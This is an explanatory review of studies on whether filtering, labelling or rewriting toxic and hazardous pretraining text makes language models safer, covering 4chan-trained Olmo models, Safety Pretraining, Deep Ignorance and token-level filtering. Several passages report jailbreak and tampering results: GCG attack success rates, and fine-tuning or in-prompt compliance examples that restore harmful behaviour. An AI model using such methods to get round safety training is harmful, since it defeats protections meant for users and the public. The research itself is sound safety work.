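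The base model's behaviors can also return after further fine-tuning, which tends to weaken the effects of post-training. Many developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can fine-tune those models for another purpose. A fair test of a filter therefore compares post-trained models, ideally both before and after further fine-tuning.

### Detoxifying models trained on 4chan

Li and colleagues mixed 4chan posts into C4 to test whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They used the open Olmo-1B design and trained every model on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus 4chan posts in proportions from 0 to 25%. They pretrained each version twice with different random seeds.

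The researchers then tried several treatments. The simplest was a prompt instruction to be respectful and unbiased. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Both used general-purpose datasets.

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that collect information from earlier words. For each head, the researchers look for a direction in its output that separates toxic from harmless text. During generation, they shift the output of the 30 most suitable heads away from toxicity by a weak, medium or strong amount.

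The table compares the clean model with the one pretrained on data with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the Perspective API's rating of the continuations, from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
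| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the comparison model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Its advantage ranged from less than 2 points on ToxiGen after supervised fine-tuning to 20 points after weak steering.

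The extra toxic text had little effect on general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

### The entanglement argument

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models seem to have more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

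Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or points the opposite way. Entanglement determines the side effects of steering. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with slang, pushing the text's representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the slang direction. The hypothesis is that a model that rarely sees toxic text stores toxicity in a direction it shares with more common concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts.

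The researchers first tested this in a toy model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes, each producing four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to store. One process supplied less data than the others, and the researchers varied how much less, training ten models on each dataset. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

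√( (N − M) / ((N − 1) × M) )

With 12 features and four dimensions, this is 0.43. The well-represented features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that average as the researchers supplied more data.

A real model has much more room to keep features separate. Li and colleagues give Olmo-1B's width as 1,024 dimensions. With 3,072 features in that many dimensions, the formula allows an entanglement as low as 0.03. The toy models didn't reach their minimum, and real ones may not either. Still, a very wide model might keep toxicity fairly separate after seeing only a little of it, just as junk data harms large models less than small ones. The benefit of extra toxic text could then shrink as models grow.

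For the Olmo models, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the output of each attention head for 8,960 ToxiGen texts. They didn't measure entanglement itself. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

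Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists include names of groups, such as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the 4chan model. The direction may therefore partly encode mentions of minorities. If so, steering away from it would repeat the mistake of C4's word list. They didn't test whether steered models avoid writing about these groups.

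### Limits of the 4chan experiment

Strong steering produced the most striking result, a ToxiGen score of 2.6, but it also made the 4chan model much worse at predicting text. The model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%. A model that writes less coherently may score as less toxic for that reason alone.

Comparing the two models at similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which barely raises either model's loss, the 4chan model is less toxic on both, by 20 points on ToxiGen but only about 5 on RealToxicityPrompts.

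The choice of data could explain why the results on ToxiGen are so much more favourable. Li and colleagues don't state which texts they used to find the steering directions, but the only head probes they describe were trained on ToxiGen. If they steered with those probes, they tuned the method to the kind of text they tested it on. The clean model had the same advantage, so this alone wouldn't create the gap between the models, but it could widen the gap if the 4chan model learned ToxiGen's particular features more easily. RealToxicityPrompts would then be the better guide to how well steering works on other text.

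DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probes. On RealToxicityPrompts, it reduced the 4chan model's toxicity from 46.1 to 13.0 and the clean model's only from 31.2 to 29.7, at almost the same loss. This is the best evidence in the paper that toxic pretraining data helps later training. The result is rather surprising, because supervised fine-tuning on general-purpose data left the two models only about 2 points apart. No one seems to have replicated it independently.

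More toxic text helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After fine-tuning or DPO, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15%, but less than a point below those at 10%. With 5%, DPO already gave about half of the benefit, with scores of 33.9 on ToxiGen and 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Developers deciding whether to filter are mostly choosing among smaller amounts of toxic data. Mendu and colleagues count about 4% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, and about 2% of pages in C4, the experiment's "clean" corpus. The experiment's toxic data also came from 4chan, where posts are short and densely abusive, while the documents a toxicity filter removes from the web include novels and news reports. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a concentrated source of abuse, which may differ from the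 effect of leaving the worst 5% of an ordinary crawl in place. The models were small too, with MMLU scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The researchers interpret the gap under strong steering as a sign that toxic pretraining makes models more robust, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if both models were equally vulnerable. The 4chan model was also the one with the very high loss.

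### Pretraining only on the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests instead of insults. They rated web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They then gave all the models the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

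Immediately after this post-training, the rate was near zero for every model compared, whatever its pretraining data. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
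| The same, plus rewritten text from scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the finished model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This fits the argument of Li and colleagues, but Maini and colleagues used a different remedy. They had a language model rewrite unsafe pages to explain their risks or context, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child about a historical atrocity. A model can apparently benefit from learning about harmful subjects without training on the original pages.

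The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence against an ordinary toxicity filter, because the experiment kept only the safest category and discarded everything with even a mild concern. Removing only the text scored 4 or 5 would have been closer to removing the worst. The experiment also had no version that removed an equal amount of text at random, so the loss of variety may have caused part of the rise. The later gains are larger, but they come from text that the researchers added, much of which demonstrates the behaviour that the test rewards.

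### Removing a field of knowledge

Filters that target a subject have had more lasting effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to a hazardous area of biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, removing 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus. A milder version sent some flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

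The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did no worse on unrelated tests. This effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress the same knowledge after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. However, the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

A model should decline to discuss a dangerous subject even if it knows nothing about it, but filtering might make this harder to teach. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu with the medical content filtered out. One filter dropped whole documents, another replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, and a third left those tokens visible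 but didn't train the model to predict them.

The filtered models still represented the difference between medical and other text. Linear probes on their internal representations separated medical from other tokens only slightly less accurately than probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The largest models were then trained to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens refused unseen health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably more refusals of ordinary questions. The filtered model whose pretraining text kept those tokens visible refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

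The model trained on document-filtered data did much worse. It refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to tell them apart. The encouraging result for token-level filtering may not carry over to toxicity filters, both because most of them also remove whole documents and because they target a different subject.

Rathi and Radford argue that their findings don't contradict the work on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only needs to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a filtered model has learned the words but not their toxic use. Rathi and Radford tested this explanation by using probes to separate two medical fields, neurology and infectious disease. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one because both fields were unfamiliar. A filtered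 model can learn to refuse a whole subject but not to treat its parts differently.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably suppress precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents. They don't expect it to do the same for tendencies, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge. They offer this speculation to reconcile their results with those of Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

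Filters can plausibly remove knowledge of a specific technique more completely than they remove toxicity. If the facts about a technique appear in 1,000 documents and a filter catches 98% of them, only 20 remain, and some may be incomplete. If a corpus of a billion pages contains 40 million toxic ones and a filter catches half, 20 million remain, which is plenty to learn from. Even a model that had seen no insults could learn the pattern from a few examples, since it already knows the words, but it could not work out a complicated laboratory procedure that way.

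Knowledge is also more expensive to restore than behavior. An attacker needs a collection of accurate specialist text to restore the knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the dataset and tests for their own experiments. Restoring rudeness or compliance takes text that demonstrates it, which costs almost nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on the models of Maini and colleagues, fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests and trying other attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of compliance. On average, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and they were particularly vulnerable to examples in the prompt. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the comparison with the biology models is loose because the biology models were four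 times as large, had different training data, and were tested on factual knowledge instead of willingness to comply.

Toxicity may involve both specific knowledge and a general ability to be rude. Some hateful posts rely on coded phrases or obscure stereotypes that a model can learn only from text that uses them. A filter could remove that knowledge but leave the general ability. The large losses on DynaHate in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues would fit this, since DynaHate contains difficult cases, but they didn't sort their results by whether a post required special knowledge.

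### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it as toxic. The model then learns what abuse looks like, and developers can use a label in the prompt to steer it away from writing abuse. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tried this at NVIDIA in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split a corpus into pieces of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." before most pieces that scored at least 0.5, and a sentence calling the text non-toxic before most pieces that scored below 0.1. They left the rest unlabeled.

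A comparison filter replaced all pieces scoring 0.5 or more, 4.1% of the total, with harmless ones. Across four model configurations with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by an average of 17%. Labelling reduced it by an average of 61% when the prompt began with a non-toxic label. The label in the prompt accounted for 54 of those 61 percentage points. A model with 8.3 billion parameters gave similar results, with reductions of 20% for filtering and 70% for labelling.

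These figures exaggerate the advantage of labelling over filtering. A model that has learned its corpus perfectly should continue a prompt marked "non-toxic" exactly as if it had trained only on the pieces with that mark:

P(text | prompt, label) after training on everything = P(text | prompt) after training only on text with that label

Here the non-toxic label applied only to pieces with a toxicity score below 0.1, about 35% of the corpus, so an equivalent filter would have discarded 65% of the corpus, not 4%. When Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 at 0.1, toxic generation fell by 36% on toxic prompts and 55% on the others, which is much closer to the effect of the labels. The advantage of labelling is that it can approximate the effect of a very strict filter while the model still learns from the text that filter would discard.

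The effect on detection is less clear. On four tests of whether a model recognises offensive posts, labelling improved scores by 1.3% and the filter with replacement by 2.5%. Another filter, which removed 2.5% of the documents without replacing them, reduced detection by 8%. Prabhumoye and colleagues attribute the better result partly to keeping the amount of data constant, but a 2.5% loss of text seems unlikely to cause an 8% drop by itself. They tested the filter without replacement on a single small model, with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, so the drop may be mostly noise.

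Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each training sentence according to its toxicity score, then generated text from the "good" marker. In models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile, the average toxicity score of unprompted text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a 92% drop. Of the methods they compared, which included filtering, this one gave the best tradeoff between low toxicity and similarity to the output of GPT-3. They used the same classifier to label the training data and score the results, so the true improvement may be smaller.

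Korbak and colleagues also trained models normally and added labelled text only in fine-tuning. Even after up to 1.6 billion tokens of it, these models remained much more toxic than models that had labels from the start. They conclude that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose models benefited from unlabelled abuse, but both groups found that a model can become less toxic without anyone removing toxic text, provided that something later specifies which kind of text to produce.

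Maini and colleagues added a similar warning to their rewritten data by inserting a special tag at random positions in unsafe text. During generation, their software tries several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, this lowered the attack success rate to about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning. The rate was about 30% for a model trained with the tag only during post-training. That model apparently had standard pretraining, without the other additions, so the timing of the tags may account for only part of the difference.

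A model trained with toxicity labels can still produce toxic text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user can request it by supplying the opposite label. A company that controls the prompt can prevent this, but the publisher of an open model cannot. The labels also reflect the classifier's biases. If the classifier wrongly labels a dialect as toxic, the model may avoid writing in it, but will at least have learned to read it.

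Li and colleagues compared their approach with NVIDIA's labels on the Olmo design. The labelled models scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, close to the 4chan model with weak steering, but 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than the clean model. Li and colleagues seem to have labelled the clean corpus, which would have given the models few toxic examples. Labelling the corpus that includes 4chan posts would make the comparison more useful.

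More recent work adds good examples without labelling or removing the bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic documents into an ordinary pretraining mix to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The method complements post-training and has only a marginal effect on general ability. It also doesn't obviously require developers to filter the rest of the corpus for alignment.
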